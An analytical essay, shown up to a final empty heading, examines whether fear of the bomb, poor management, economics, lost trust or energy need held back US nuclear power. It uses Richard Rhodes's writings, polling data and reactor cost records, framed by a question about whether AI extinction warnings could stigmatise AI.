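# Richard Rhodes on nuclear fear, and whether extinction warnings could stigmatise useful AI

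## What did Rhodes say held nuclear power back?

Richard Rhodes is an American historian who won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Since the early 1990s he has argued that the United States turned away from nuclear power partly because Americans feared it more than its risks warranted.

Some people cite nuclear power as a precedent when they worry that repeated expert warnings about human extinction may leave a lasting stigma on AI that is useful and reasonably safe. The comparison assumes that fear of the bomb spread to reactors and that this fear held the nuclear industry back. Rhodes has said things that support both claims, but he has also blamed utility managers, regulators, interest rates and the way Americans organised their electricity industry. The weight he gives to each cause varies considerably between texts.

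### Reactors, bombs and meltdowns

A reactor and an atomic bomb both run on fission. When a neutron hits the right kind of uranium atom, the atom splits, giving off energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium atoms are fissile in this way. In a power reactor, the chain reaction runs at a steady rate, and its heat boils water to make steam that drives turbines. A bomb needs a far higher concentration of fissile atoms so that the reaction can grow uncontrollably in an instant. Rhodes explained in *Chernobyl* (1993), an excerpt from his book *Nuclear Renewal* on the website of the American television series FRONTLINE, that no commercial reactor contains uranium-235 or plutonium at that concentration.

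A reactor's fuel can melt if it loses cooling. In most Western designs, the water that cools the core also slows the neutrons, and the chain reaction needs slow neutrons, so losing the water stops the reaction. But the fragments of atoms that have already split keep decaying, and can give off enough heat to melt the fuel. Western plants enclose the core in a containment building of steel and concrete, which should hold in any radioactive material that escapes from it.

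This is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A pressure valve malfunctioned before dawn, and technical failures and human error made the problem worse, according to PBS's *Meltdown at Three Mile Island* (1999). By 5.30 a.m. more than a third of the cooling water, about 32,000 gallons, had poured out through the valve, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*. A pop station's traffic reporter raised the first public alarm more than four hours after the accident began, when he wondered why volunteer firemen had gathered near the plant. Part of the core melted. The radiation biologist John Moulder told the film-maker Jon Palfreman (1997) that most people nearby received 2 to 10 millirem of radiation. An average American gets about 350 millirem a year, mostly from natural sources.

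Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a different kind of accident. On 26 April 1986, engineers ran an electrical experiment after disconnecting the reactor's main safety systems. The reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to cool the core. The water also absorbed neutrons, which held the reaction down. When the water began to boil, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the reaction sped up. The operators inserted the control rods to stop it, but their graphite tips raised the power further. Steam and gases blew the reactor apart. The reactor had no containment building, and the graphite burned for days.

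### 1993: mostly the managers

*Nuclear Renewal* is a short book about what went wrong with the American nuclear industry and how to fix it. A Kirkus review from the time lists Rhodes's causes in order of importance. He put most of the blame on "strikingly poor management". Utility executives did not understand the technology, stayed uninvolved and grew complacent, so some plants ran well and made money while others did neither. He then blamed needlessly adversarial regulation, rising interest rates (which hurt because utilities pay for plants years before selling any power), a misinformed antinuclear movement, and accidents such as Three Mile Island.

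Rhodes's own words in the Chernobyl excerpt fit this ranking. He called the difficulties of both the Soviet and American programmes "predominantly managerial". Officials in both countries had oversold the technology. Americans liked to say that nuclear power was just another way to boil water, and a Soviet official compared reactors to furnaces and their operators to stokers. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Rhodes quoted the scholar James Jasper's judgement that it had put itself, along with the congressional committee that oversaw it, outside normal political accountability.

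In the book, Rhodes said that the apparent danger of nuclear power troubled Americans more than anything else about it. But neither the review nor the excerpt traces this fear to the bomb. Rhodes used Hiroshima only for comparison, citing an estimate that Chernobyl released as much radioactivity as ten Hiroshimas and adding that it polluted the countryside much more than ten such bombs would have.

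Rhodes also sympathised with public worry about nuclear power. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that Chernobyl would eventually cause about 16,000 deaths worldwide, and pointed out that air pollution from American coal plants killed as many people every year. Rhodes called the comparison "instructive but inappropriate", because the rest of the world had not chosen to take the Soviet risk. His remedies suggest that he thought the problem was management. He wanted a more centralised industry, regulators who cooperated with utilities, incentives for towns that accept a plant, and highly trained staff who never treat the work as routine.

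### 1997: fear, and the luxury of indulging it

Four years later Rhodes presented FRONTLINE's *Nuclear Reaction* (1997), a documentary with a different emphasis. The film was about why Americans had turned against a technology that many nuclear scientists thought posed only trivial risks to the public. Palfreman wrote, produced and directed it, so it is hard to say how much of the narration is in Rhodes's own words.

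The film brings in the bomb almost at once. It shows Rhodes at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned burial site for American nuclear waste, then goes back to the first atomic test, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and his awe at the news as a boy. According to the film, hopes of limitless electricity had to compete from then on with images of explosions, the end of civilisation and monstrous mutations. Hank Jenkins-Smith, who studied public attitudes at the University of New Mexico, tells Palfreman that what most people know about nuclear matters is a mix of mostly negative images, including nuclear war. When he asks a focus group for the first thing that "nuclear power" brings to mind, the answers are disaster, trouble, disgusting, dangerous and radiation. These answers are decent evidence of dread, though nobody in the group mentions a bomb.

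Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who treated phobias, gave the film its theory of fear. He had come to the subject by watching 13 hours of network news about nuclear power, and he found that nearly all of it concerned things that might have happened. He offered four reasons why people fear nuclear power out of proportion to its record:

- **Catastrophe.** People fear deaths that come all at once. In the full interview, FRONTLINE's *Dr. Robert DuPont*, he compared 600 deaths in plane crashes in a bad year, all of them news, with 150 a day on the roads.
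- **Control.** A driver feels safer than an airline passenger, though the passenger is better protected. Utilities, governments and scientists control a reactor, and its neighbours do not.
- **Unfamiliarity.** DuPont thought this was probably the most important of the four. He treated people who feared elevators by having them ride elevators, and he would have put reactors in the middle of cities.
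- **Lack of need.** Most Americans believed they could get their electricity from coal, oil or windmills.

The bomb is not on this list. DuPont raised it only in the longer interview, where he added that the word "nuclear" and the Cold War had erased the distinction between a bomb and a power plant for millions of people. He also said that frightened people could demand safety measures beyond what public health requires, which would raise costs and let opponents win the argument on economics. If he was right, high costs alone do not refute the fear explanation, though working out how much of the increase came from fear would require the cost history of actual plants. DuPont told FRONTLINE that he had no stake in the industry, but NZPA's *Nuclear fear a phobia* reported that the US Energy Department had agreed in 1984 to pay him $85,000 to see whether nuclear fears could be overcome.

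The film then turns to France, which got about 75 percent of its electricity from reactors. In the village of Civaux, half a mile from a new plant, Rhodes could find nobody who was afraid. He credited familiarity (six million French people had toured nuclear plants), trust in engineers and, above all, need. France had almost no fuel of its own to fall back on after the 1973 oil crisis. The narration also gives a cause unrelated to fear. The French picked one American reactor design and had one utility run everything, while American utilities built many designs in "a messy and expensive free-for-all".

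The French case suggests that fear alone does not explain the American outcome. According to Palfreman's *Why the French Like Nuclear Energy*, a companion article to the film, surveys by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that many French people had much the same negative images, and the same fears of radiation and disaster, as Americans. France built 56 reactors anyway. But fear did stop projects when people saw no benefit to themselves. People in rural regions that had lobbied for a power plant rioted when engineers came to dig exploratory holes for a waste site, and the government halted the work in 1990. So fear seems to block a technology mainly where people distrust those in charge of it or think they can do without it.

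Rhodes suggests something similar in closing. He says Americans had not needed nuclear power and so could "enjoy the luxury of investing it with our nuclear fears". This is a weaker claim than saying that fear killed the industry. On this account, Americans lost little by giving in to fear because they had plenty of cheap coal and gas.

The Nuclear Control Institute, a group that campaigned against using plutonium as fuel, took the film to be making the stronger claim and rejected it. In a rebuttal on FRONTLINE's website, the institute blamed the industry's decline on poor economics, the unsolved waste problem, the industry's determination to use plutonium that could also go into bombs, and the public's legitimate safety concerns after the two accidents. Some of this is unfair to the film, whose narrator calls nuclear power one of the most expensive ways Americans had of making electricity.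 Other points are stronger. An engineer in the film says that melted fuel cannot get out of an American containment building. The institute replied that the government's nuclear regulator recognised accidents in which steam or hydrogen explosions could rupture the building and release large amounts of radiation. The institute was proved right in 2011, when fuel melted in reactors of American design at Fukushima in Japan and radiation spread over the surrounding countryside.

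The two sides also disagreed over the death toll at Chernobyl. The film gives 31 deaths, some curable thyroid cancers in children and a slightly raised cancer risk. The institute expected long-term deaths in the tens of thousands. Rhodes had printed Cohen's figure of 16,000 four years earlier, and the film would have been fairer if it had included it. The film could also have been fairer about consent. The institute complained that experts ignore the difference between risks people choose and risks others impose on them. DuPont did discuss that difference, but as a quirk of psychology, whereas Rhodes had treated it as a fair objection in 1993.

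Distrust was another obstacle, and it is easy to confuse with fear. In a *New York Daily News* review of the film, collected in FRONTLINE's *press reactions*, Eric Mink wrote that the American nuclear establishment lacked credibility because of 40 years of lies and deceptions. During the Three Mile Island accident, a bubble of hydrogen formed inside the plant. According to *Nuclear Power*, an essay on the accident, Senate majority leader Robert Byrd complained that the industry had assured the country "time and time again" that this was impossible. People who stop believing an industry after such an episode may still overestimate the danger, but their reaction is not simply a phobia.

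### 2000: waste, coal and plutonium

The third text, *The Need for Nuclear Power* (Rhodes and Beller, 2000), is an essay that Rhodes wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with Denis Beller, a nuclear engineer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It does not mention Hiroshima. Rhodes and Beller argued that waste disposal had become a political problem because of "widespread fear disproportionate to the reality of risk". They also argued that a coal plant releases about 100 times as much radioactivity as a nuclear plant of the same size, yet the law made only the nuclear plant pay for expensive systems to limit such releases. Under equal rules, they wrote, coal power would no longer be cheaper than nuclear power.

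The physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, replied in a letter to the journal. He did not oppose nuclear power. *Atom Option*, an article on his website, puts the radiation toll of Three Mile Island at less than one statistical death. In the letter he agreed with the sentence about disproportionate fear of waste exactly as written. But he thought the costly systems were there for a good reason, since a nuclear plant has to contain about a million times more radioactivity than a coal plant. A comparison of what the two release in normal operation leaves out that difference. He also denied that France, Sweden and Japan had shown waste disposal to be a solved engineering problem, because nobody had yet put a ton of spent fuel or reprocessing waste permanently underground.

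Garwin also corrected the death figures. Rhodes and Beller had given 37 lives lost a year per gigawatt for coal and one for nuclear, and they doubted even the one. Garwin started from United Nations estimates that nuclear power exposes the world's population to 152 person-sieverts of radiation if plants use their fuel once, and 341 if they recycle it. At 0.04 fatal cancers per person-sievert, those doses would cause about 6 and 13 deaths respectively, spread over 10,000 years. He concluded that Rhodes and Beller must have left out everything after the first 500 years. His figures still favour nuclear power over coal. They also assume that even tiny doses carry a proportionate risk of cancer, which Rhodes and Beller rejected, so the two estimates differ partly because of a dispute about radiation biology.

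Their third cause was the end of reprocessing, which means separating plutonium and unused uranium from spent fuel so that reactors can use them again. In 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely, citing the risk of nuclear proliferation, the spread of weapons to more countries or groups. Rhodes and Beller attributed this to "proliferation fears", a phrase that makes it sound like the public's fear of waste. But Carter's decision didn't rest on a mistake about physics, as the fear that a power plant could explode like Hiroshima does. It was a policy judgement about a real link, because reactors breed plutonium and plutonium can be used in bombs. Rhodes and Beller concede that India extracted weapons plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor.

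The two sides disputed the size of the risk. Rhodes and Beller argued that spent fuel is too radioactive for terrorists to process, that bombs made from power-reactor plutonium would be hot and unreliable, and that nobody had ever diverted plutonium from the British or French plants. The Nuclear Control Institute answered, in its rebuttal on FRONTLINE's site, that a bomb needs less than 15 pounds of plutonium. A group of former American weapons designers had concluded, in a study for the institute, that terrorists could build a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium. Plants that handle plutonium by the ton also cannot measure it precisely enough to notice every theft. A reasonable person could take either side. Carter may have been wrong about proliferation, but that would not mean his decision came from irrational dread.

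Reprocessing probably would not have rescued the industry either. Rhodes and Beller wrote that recycling could make fuel supplies last for thousands of years. According to Garwin, recycling in ordinary reactors adds about 20 percent and costs much more than the uranium it saves, and larger gains would require a fleet of breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they use. The institute put the price of mixed plutonium-uranium fuel at four to eight times that of standard fuel. The decision to give up recycling may have done more harm to the industry's image. Jenkins-Smith suggests in the film that it packaged all the bad attributes of nuclear power as waste, with little of value left in it to win anyone over. If he is right, the policy caused some of the fear of waste.

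### Later: the opponents, and the bomb again

Rhodes had earlier written a book that put utility executives first among those to blame, but after 2000 he said more about the people who opposed nuclear power. In *Civilization and the Significance of Nuclear Development*, a speech to the Japanese nuclear industry, Rhodes (2001) said that young people in rich countries condemned industrial technology most sharply, though they had gained most from it. He blamed most of the human damage from Chernobyl on the Soviet government, which had stocked its fallout shelters with iodine tablets that could have protected children's thyroids, and then denied that there was any risk. By *Energy: A Human History* (2018), opponents of nuclear power had become a main subject. Fouquet wrote in *Nature* that the last third of the book is a critique of the antinuclear lobby, and that this skews the whole book. In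 a hostile review, *Is nuclear power a solution to the climate crisis?*, Fitz (2018) objected that Rhodes had likened critics such as Ralph Nader to Thomas Malthus and other "anti-humanists".

Rhodes made his plainest statement about the bomb in a 2013 essay, which Scientific American's *Richard Rhodes on the need for nuclear power* quotes at length. He had opposed nuclear power at first, until physicists he respected, among them Hans Bethe and Luis Alvarez, talked him through the risks and benefits. Now he thought he understood the "fundamental and unacknowledged source of nuclear fear". Nuclear testing, nuclear crises and nuclear power had all begun together after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the peaceful technology "was tarred with the same brush as the Bomb". His example was a review by the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, who had argued that recycling plutonium from breeder reactors would greatly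 increase the risk of nuclear war. But Hertsgaard's argument was about proliferation, and Rhodes granted in the same passage that the plutonium could go into weapons. Hertsgaard's worry about a real route from reactors to bombs is poor evidence that most people's dread of reactors began at Hiroshima.

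## Did fear of the bomb become fear of reactors?

Many Americans connect reactors with bombs, and a message about one can change what they think of the other. But most Americans supported nuclear power until the late 1970s, including the years when they most feared nuclear war, and most support it again today. The bomb probably made reactors easier to fear, but that alone was not enough to turn the public against them.

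### From radium to radioactive waste

Spencer Weart, a historian who used to run the American Institute of Physics' history centre, has made the fullest case for the bomb association. His history starts well before 1945. Weart (1992), in *Fears, Fantasies and Fallout*, recalls that within a year of the discovery of nuclear energy, the chemist Frederick Soddy compared the Earth to a storehouse of explosives and said that a man who could release that energy "could destroy the Earth if he chose". H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1913. In the 1936 film *The Invisible Ray*, Boris Karloff played a scientist who went mad after a dose of his own radiation and killed people by touching them.

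People also expected wonderful things from radioactivity. By 1930 Americans could buy about 100 patent medicines containing radium. When Weart counted American magazine headlines about radiation between 1900 and 1940, three quarters were neutral or evenly split between good news and bad, according to *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, David Ropeik's review of Weart's 2012 book in Scientific American.

People already had images of doom and mad scientists in mind when they heard about Hiroshima. An NBC commentator told listeners, "For all we know, we have created a Frankenstein." But Weart thinks most people then preferred to ignore the subject and leave it to experts.

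This changed after the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. Mothers began to worry that their children's milk contained strontium-90 from bomb tests. Weart writes that people had seen radioactivity as a mixture of white and black magic, and that it now seemed only harmful. Gordin (2012), in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, another review of the book, points out that Weart dates the great escalation of fear to this test. Rhodes dated it to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

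The first fully commercial American reactor started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Fear of nuclear war peaked during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and then eased, and a treaty ended most atmospheric testing in 1963. Weart argues that people then transferred their anxiety, along with its language of monsters and pollution, to civilian reactors. Radioactive waste replaced fallout as the invisible poison. Weart says the public and technical experts disagree more about waste than about any other issue.

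A history of images can show that people came to talk about reactors as they had talked about fallout, but not how many of them opposed reactors for that reason. Gordin also objects that the connection was never purely symbolic. Besides the plutonium route that had worried Carter, he points to the uranium mines that supply both reactors and warheads, and to the Atomic Energy Commission, which made weapons while promoting power plants.

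### Easier to stop than a bomb

The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, who supported nuclear power, had an explanation that doesn't depend on people subconsciously transferring their fear of the bomb to reactors. When opposition to nuclear arms grew around 1970, critics attacked the civilian programme as a mere justification for the military one. In *Public Perceptions of Nuclear Power*, Wilson (1994) suspected that the managers of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, had found it easier to raise support and money "to oppose a power plant than to stop a bomb". He thought people on the other side also blurred the distinction between nuclear power and weapons, and suspected that Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted the nuclear power community to back President Reagan's missile defence programme.

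Wilson offered no evidence for either suspicion. But he pointed out that nuclear power came with more public hearings than earlier technologies, which made it easy to attack. An activist who opposed the bomb could object to the local plant at a licensing hearing, but had no comparable way to object to a missile.

Governments exploited the association as well. According to Weart, President Eisenhower created the Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s largely as propaganda to calm fear of nuclear weapons. In *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes* (2022), the political scientist Jonathon Baron describes both supporters and opponents of nuclear power as trying to change how closely the public associated it with nuclear weapons.

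### Thirty hazards

Psychologists began to measure the fear in the mid-1970s. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to judge the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants ranked them, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky (*Rating the Risks*). The participants were three lay groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students and members of the Active Club, a community-service organisation) and a small group of professional risk assessors.

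Slovic (1994) reports in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power* that the League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked medical X-rays seventh, higher than the lay groups, which ranked them between 17th and 24th.

The X-ray result rules out the simple explanation that people feared nuclear power because they feared radiation in general, but it does not show that the bomb made the difference. When the researchers asked about nine qualities of each risk, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all the undesirable ones. Participants saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded, and thought it had very little benefit. They saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar and less likely to kill. People could have made all these distinctions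 in a world without nuclear weapons.

The possibility of disaster seems to have mattered most. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. This comparison overstates the public's error because prompt deaths exclude later cancers. Still, Cohen's estimate of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl was far below 100,000.

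Slovic's best evidence that people associate reactors with the bomb comes from another question, in which he and his colleagues asked people to describe the consequences of a "typical reactor accident". The answers resembled descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear war. People gave such answers even before Three Mile Island, and more extreme ones afterwards. But the participants were not nationally representative. *Images of disaster*, which reports this research, relied mostly on surveys at the University of Oregon and among League of Women Voters members in Eugene, Oregon, and described the views of "some members of the antinuclear public".

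Slovic also gave a reason why people might imagine such destruction without thinking of Hiroshima. The earliest technical risk assessments of reactors described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and devastation over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and these projections received enormous publicity. Someone who repeated what they had read about them could therefore describe something like a nuclear war.

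### What the word "nuclear" does

A more recent experiment by Abdulla and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the name "nuclear". *Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), a review of fifty years of opinion research for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, describes how participants designed a mix of energy sources to cut carbon emissions. Some saw only the calculated risks of each source, and others saw the names as well. Those who saw the names included 40 percent less nuclear power.

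The word "nuclear" also affects attitudes to fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms and can't cause a runaway chain reaction. According to *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026), people have more positive associations with "fusion energy" than with "nuclear fusion", and those who connect fusion more closely with fission support it less. So the word can carry a bad reputation from one technology to another. But "nuclear" also brings to mind Chernobyl and buried waste, so these results don't show how much of the bad reputation came from weapons.

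Surveys suggest that people associate nuclear energy with the bomb, but that the bomb does not dominate their views. In a 2015 study, "war" and "bomb" were among the most common associations with nuclear energy. However, de Kirby and Nordhaus report that positive associations are nearly as common as negative ones across decades of research. In a 2016 University of Texas poll, more opponents of nuclear energy chose local radiation or waste storage as their greatest concern than chose a meltdown. According to Innovation News Network, worry that someone might divert spent fuel to make weapons predicts views on nuclear energy less well than other concerns do. Weart could reply that people do not know where their dread comes from, which surveys asking for their reasons cannot settle.

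Baron and Stephen Herzog got around the problem with two survey experiments in the United States, reported in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2020). The first, with a nationally representative sample of 904 people, confirmed that attitudes to civilian and military nuclear technology are related. In the second, they varied the persuasive information that 1,003 people received about each technology and found that it affected opinions about the other. Baron's follow-up experiment in 2022 again found that messages about either technology could affect attitudes to the other.

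This is good evidence that the link exists, but weaker evidence that the bomb is its source. If information about power plants also changes views on weapons, people may have one general attitude to nuclear things, which either technology can shift. Baron and Herzog say only that attitudes to weapons "may even drive" those on energy, and they call the second experiment exploratory.

People's opinions about nuclear power also change easily in surveys. In a 2025 poll by Bisconti Research, a graph showing how reliably nuclear plants run raised strong support from 29 to 44 percent. An effect measured minutes after a message may not last, and participants in 2020 can't tell us much about what changed minds in the 1970s.

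### When support fell, and when it came back

Support for nuclear power did not drop in the 1960s, as it should have if fear had moved from fallout to reactors after 1963. In a 1956 national survey, two years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, three quarters of Americans supported nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus put support at 70 to 80 percent in surveys before 1977–78. Support was lower when pollsters asked about building more plants. A 1976 Cambridge Reports poll found 48 percent in favour and 31 percent against, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

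Support for nuclear power began to decline before Three Mile Island. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* cites polls by the firm Harris in which supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s, but only by two to one in October 1978. That same month, Harris found for the first time that a clear majority, 56 percent to 35, opposed a plant in their own community.

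The accident in March 1979 cut the lead of people who wanted more nuclear plants from 26 points to 1. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, dipped again in the autumn, and stood at 12 in January 1980. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points in the week after the accident, to 30 percent.

Support fell further in the 1980s, below 40 percent in some surveys. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argues that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. De Kirby and Nordhaus doubt this, because support fell more in the few years before Chernobyl than afterwards. The earlier fall fits the bomb explanation fairly well, because fear of nuclear war had returned with Reagan's presidency, and in 1983 a huge television audience watched *The Day After*, a drama in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City.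 But oil prices were also falling, which tends to weaken support for new energy sources, so the timing does not show whether fear of war or falling oil prices mattered more.

Support for nuclear power recovered to about 50 percent in the early 1990s and has risen and fallen since. In 2016 Gallup found 54 percent opposed, the first majority against since it began asking in 1994 (Common Dreams, 2016). By 2019 Gallup found an even split, 49 to 49. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* found 77 percent in favour and 23 percent against, compared with 72 percent in favour in the *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*. The 2026 figure matches the highest level in Bisconti's series, which began at about half in 1983.

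The polling record probably overstates how much Americans like nuclear power. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* mentions sponsors from governments, research communities and the private sector. The series appears to be the one that de Kirby and Nordhaus attribute to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main advocacy group. Bisconti asks about nuclear energy as "one of the ways to provide electricity", and mentioning electricity reliably raises support. Respondents aren't offered a neutral answer, and most only somewhat favour or somewhat oppose nuclear energy. Gallup got very different results from the industry's when it asked about nuclear energy in the same terms.

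Still, researchers outside the industry have also found a recovery in support. Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) describes a Resources for the Future survey in which significantly more Americans than in 2013 called nuclear power a good way to generate electricity. Gallup's question about a plant in the respondent's own area is a harder test of support. Opposition was 45 percent in 1976, 60 percent in 1979 and 73 percent in 1986. By 2026 it had fallen to 53 percent, still higher than in 1976.

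### Why the bomb is not enough

Nuclear weapons existed throughout, so their existence alone cannot explain why support fell and then rose. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a paper from the US Council for Energy Awareness, a nuclear industry group, finds images of both promise and peril in polls from the 1940s to the 1990s. Any explanation must account for why one set of images influenced opinion more at some times than at others.

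Cold War childhoods don't seem to explain why support for nuclear power began to fall in the late 1970s. Children who practised hiding under their desks in the 1950s were adults by then, but if the experience had left them with a lasting fear of reactors, they should still be unusually hostile to them. Most surveys find that Americans over 65 support nuclear power more than younger people do, and a recent Pew survey found almost no difference.

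People's sense of how much they need the energy explains more of their support for nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite an analysis of nearly fifty years of polls in which worries about energy security accounted for about as much of the variation in support as all three major accidents combined. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44 percent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. This fits Rhodes's remark in the FRONTLINE film that Americans could afford their nuclear fears. It also helps explain the high support of the 1950s, when the government and industry promised an age of atomic abundance.

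A recent repeat of the hazard-rating study found that people still dreaded nuclear power but saw its risks as less unknown than before. Dread can evidently coexist with majority support. This is hard to reconcile with stigma in the strict sense, a mark that makes people reject a technology whatever the evidence. Bisconti thinks some stigma remains, because only 58 percent of Americans believe that most people in their community favour nuclear energy. But some of the others may be remembering older polls, or thinking of how their neighbours would react to a plant nearby.

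The need for energy does not explain the first drop, however, because energy was expensive in the late 1970s. Slovic gives more weight to accidents, the early worst-case studies and lost trust in explaining the decline. Three Mile Island came too late to have started the decline, though accidents surely made it worse. Slovic argued that people treat an accident in an unfamiliar system as a signal of worse to come, so a reactor accident that kills nobody can have larger consequences than a train wreck that kills many. The worst-case studies may explain why people imagined such enormous disasters, but Slovic said only that they had "likely contributed".

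Lost trust fits the dates better. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in science fell from more than half in 1966 to about a third in 1973, several years before support for reactors dropped sharply. The Atomic Energy Commission had done much to earn distrust. According to Weart, it dismissed public fears as hysterical and used legal manoeuvres to brush off critics. When a former chairman told a meeting of nuclear scientists and executives in 1963 to be more open to criticism, they booed him. After Three Mile Island, consistent majorities accused Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, of hiding the danger. Public trust in the industry then reached a record low, according to *Nuclear reactions*, a review of surveys from the period.

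Trust in nuclear power was partly tied to the bomb. Wilson blamed the commission's secrecy on its military work, and Weart cites a poll in which "unspoken fear of atomic war" was a main reason for misgivings about science. The weapons programme could therefore have damaged trust in nuclear power even among people who never imagined a reactor exploding like a bomb, if they noticed that the officials promising them safe reactors were used to keeping secrets.

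Slovic thought that trust, once lost, would be very hard to regain. He compared the industry to an accountant who has embezzled once, and whose later honesty does little to restore his reputation. He wrote that public relations would not help, but that strict regulation, more public control and a long record without trouble might. He conceded that people would tolerate the risks more if they felt a greater need for nuclear power, and the 2026 figures are evidence for this. Bisconti describes the present as a time of national distrust, yet support for nuclear power is at a record high.

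## How much of the US nuclear slowdown did fear cause?

Fear of reactors made American plants slower and more expensive to build, but it probably did not start the slowdown. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, largely because they needed less new capacity than expected and struggled to pay for it. No study has measured how much fear added to these problems, and none separates fear of the bomb from fear of accidents.

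### Orders dried up before Three Mile Island

In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 650-megawatt reactor at Oyster Creek from General Electric at a fixed price of $66 million. General Electric was prepared to lose money on such sales to get ahead in a new market. Demand for electricity was soaring, coal companies soon stopped cutting their prices, and other utilities rushed to buy reactors. *Nuclear Power* gives these figures for what followed:

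| Years | Reactor orders |
|---|---|
| 1966–67 | About 50, close to half of the new generating capacity that utilities bought |
| 1970–74 | 126, after subtracting cancellations |
| 1975–77 | 11 new orders, against 27 cancellations |
| 1978 | 2, which the buyer could cancel for a negligible fee, and later did |
| After the accident in March 1979 | None for more than 20 years |

Utilities cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors they ordered after 1974, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists early cancellations of two planned units at Vogtle in Georgia, in 1974, and two at Surry in Virginia, in 1977. By 2003 utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, according to the Energy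 Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

Costs also rose sharply before the Three Mile Island accident. The Office of Technology Assessment used figures from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, which are in 1982 dollars and exclude interest. A typical plant finished in 1971 cost about $430 per kilowatt of capacity, and one finished in 1978 cost $1,020. The median for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. Costs therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4 before the accident and 1.7 afterwards.

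Orders for new plants collapsed in 1975, when most Americans still told pollsters that they supported nuclear power. This timing weakens the case that public opinion caused the slowdown. But a determined minority can block a plant without majority support, so the polls do not rule out an effect of fear in those years.

### Too many plants, too little money

Electricity demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, but only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Demand doubles in about 10 years at the first rate and 27 years at the second. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the old trend, and they ended up with far more capacity than they needed. Their average reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, rose from 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982, even after all the cancellations.

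Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which few people dreaded in the same way, and this is good evidence that many reactors would have been cancelled even without public fear. But between 1972 and 1983 utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units, and in 1978 they still ordered 30 large non-nuclear generating units. Slower growth in electricity demand can't be the whole explanation, although it hurt reactors more because they cost more and took longer to build. A utility ordering a plant ten years ahead had to guess demand that far in advance.

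Utilities were also running out of money. At the start of the 1970s almost 80 percent of them had one of the top two bond ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did. In 1981 their shares sold for an average of 70 percent of book value, so issuing new shares to pay for a plant reduced the value of the existing ones. In 1980 the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, passed 21 percent.

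The industry had made things harder for itself by building big reactors before it had learned from small ones. Utilities were ordering units of nearly 1,100 megawatts when the largest American reactor with any operating history produced 200. They also had no standard design. Four reactor makers, more than ten engineering firms and over 60 utilities worked together in different combinations, so the plants were in effect custom-built.

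Some utilities controlled costs much better than others. Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost $840 per kilowatt, while the Long Island Lighting Company's Shoreham plant was expected to cost more than $3,500. Komanoff found that costs fell by 8 to 10 percent for each site on which a utility had already built. Costs were 30 to 40 percent higher in the Northeast, mainly because of wages and shorter building seasons. The gap between Duke and the Long Island Lighting Company supports Rhodes's 1993 view that managers deserved most of the blame, since both utilities worked under the same federal rules.

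However, they did not have the same neighbours. Local and state officials on Long Island refused to cooperate on an evacuation plan for Shoreham, and in 1989 the utility agreed to give up the finished plant, which had never run commercially. Opponents who feared an accident did stop this reactor, though its extraordinary cost had made it harder to defend.

### How worry turns into interest payments

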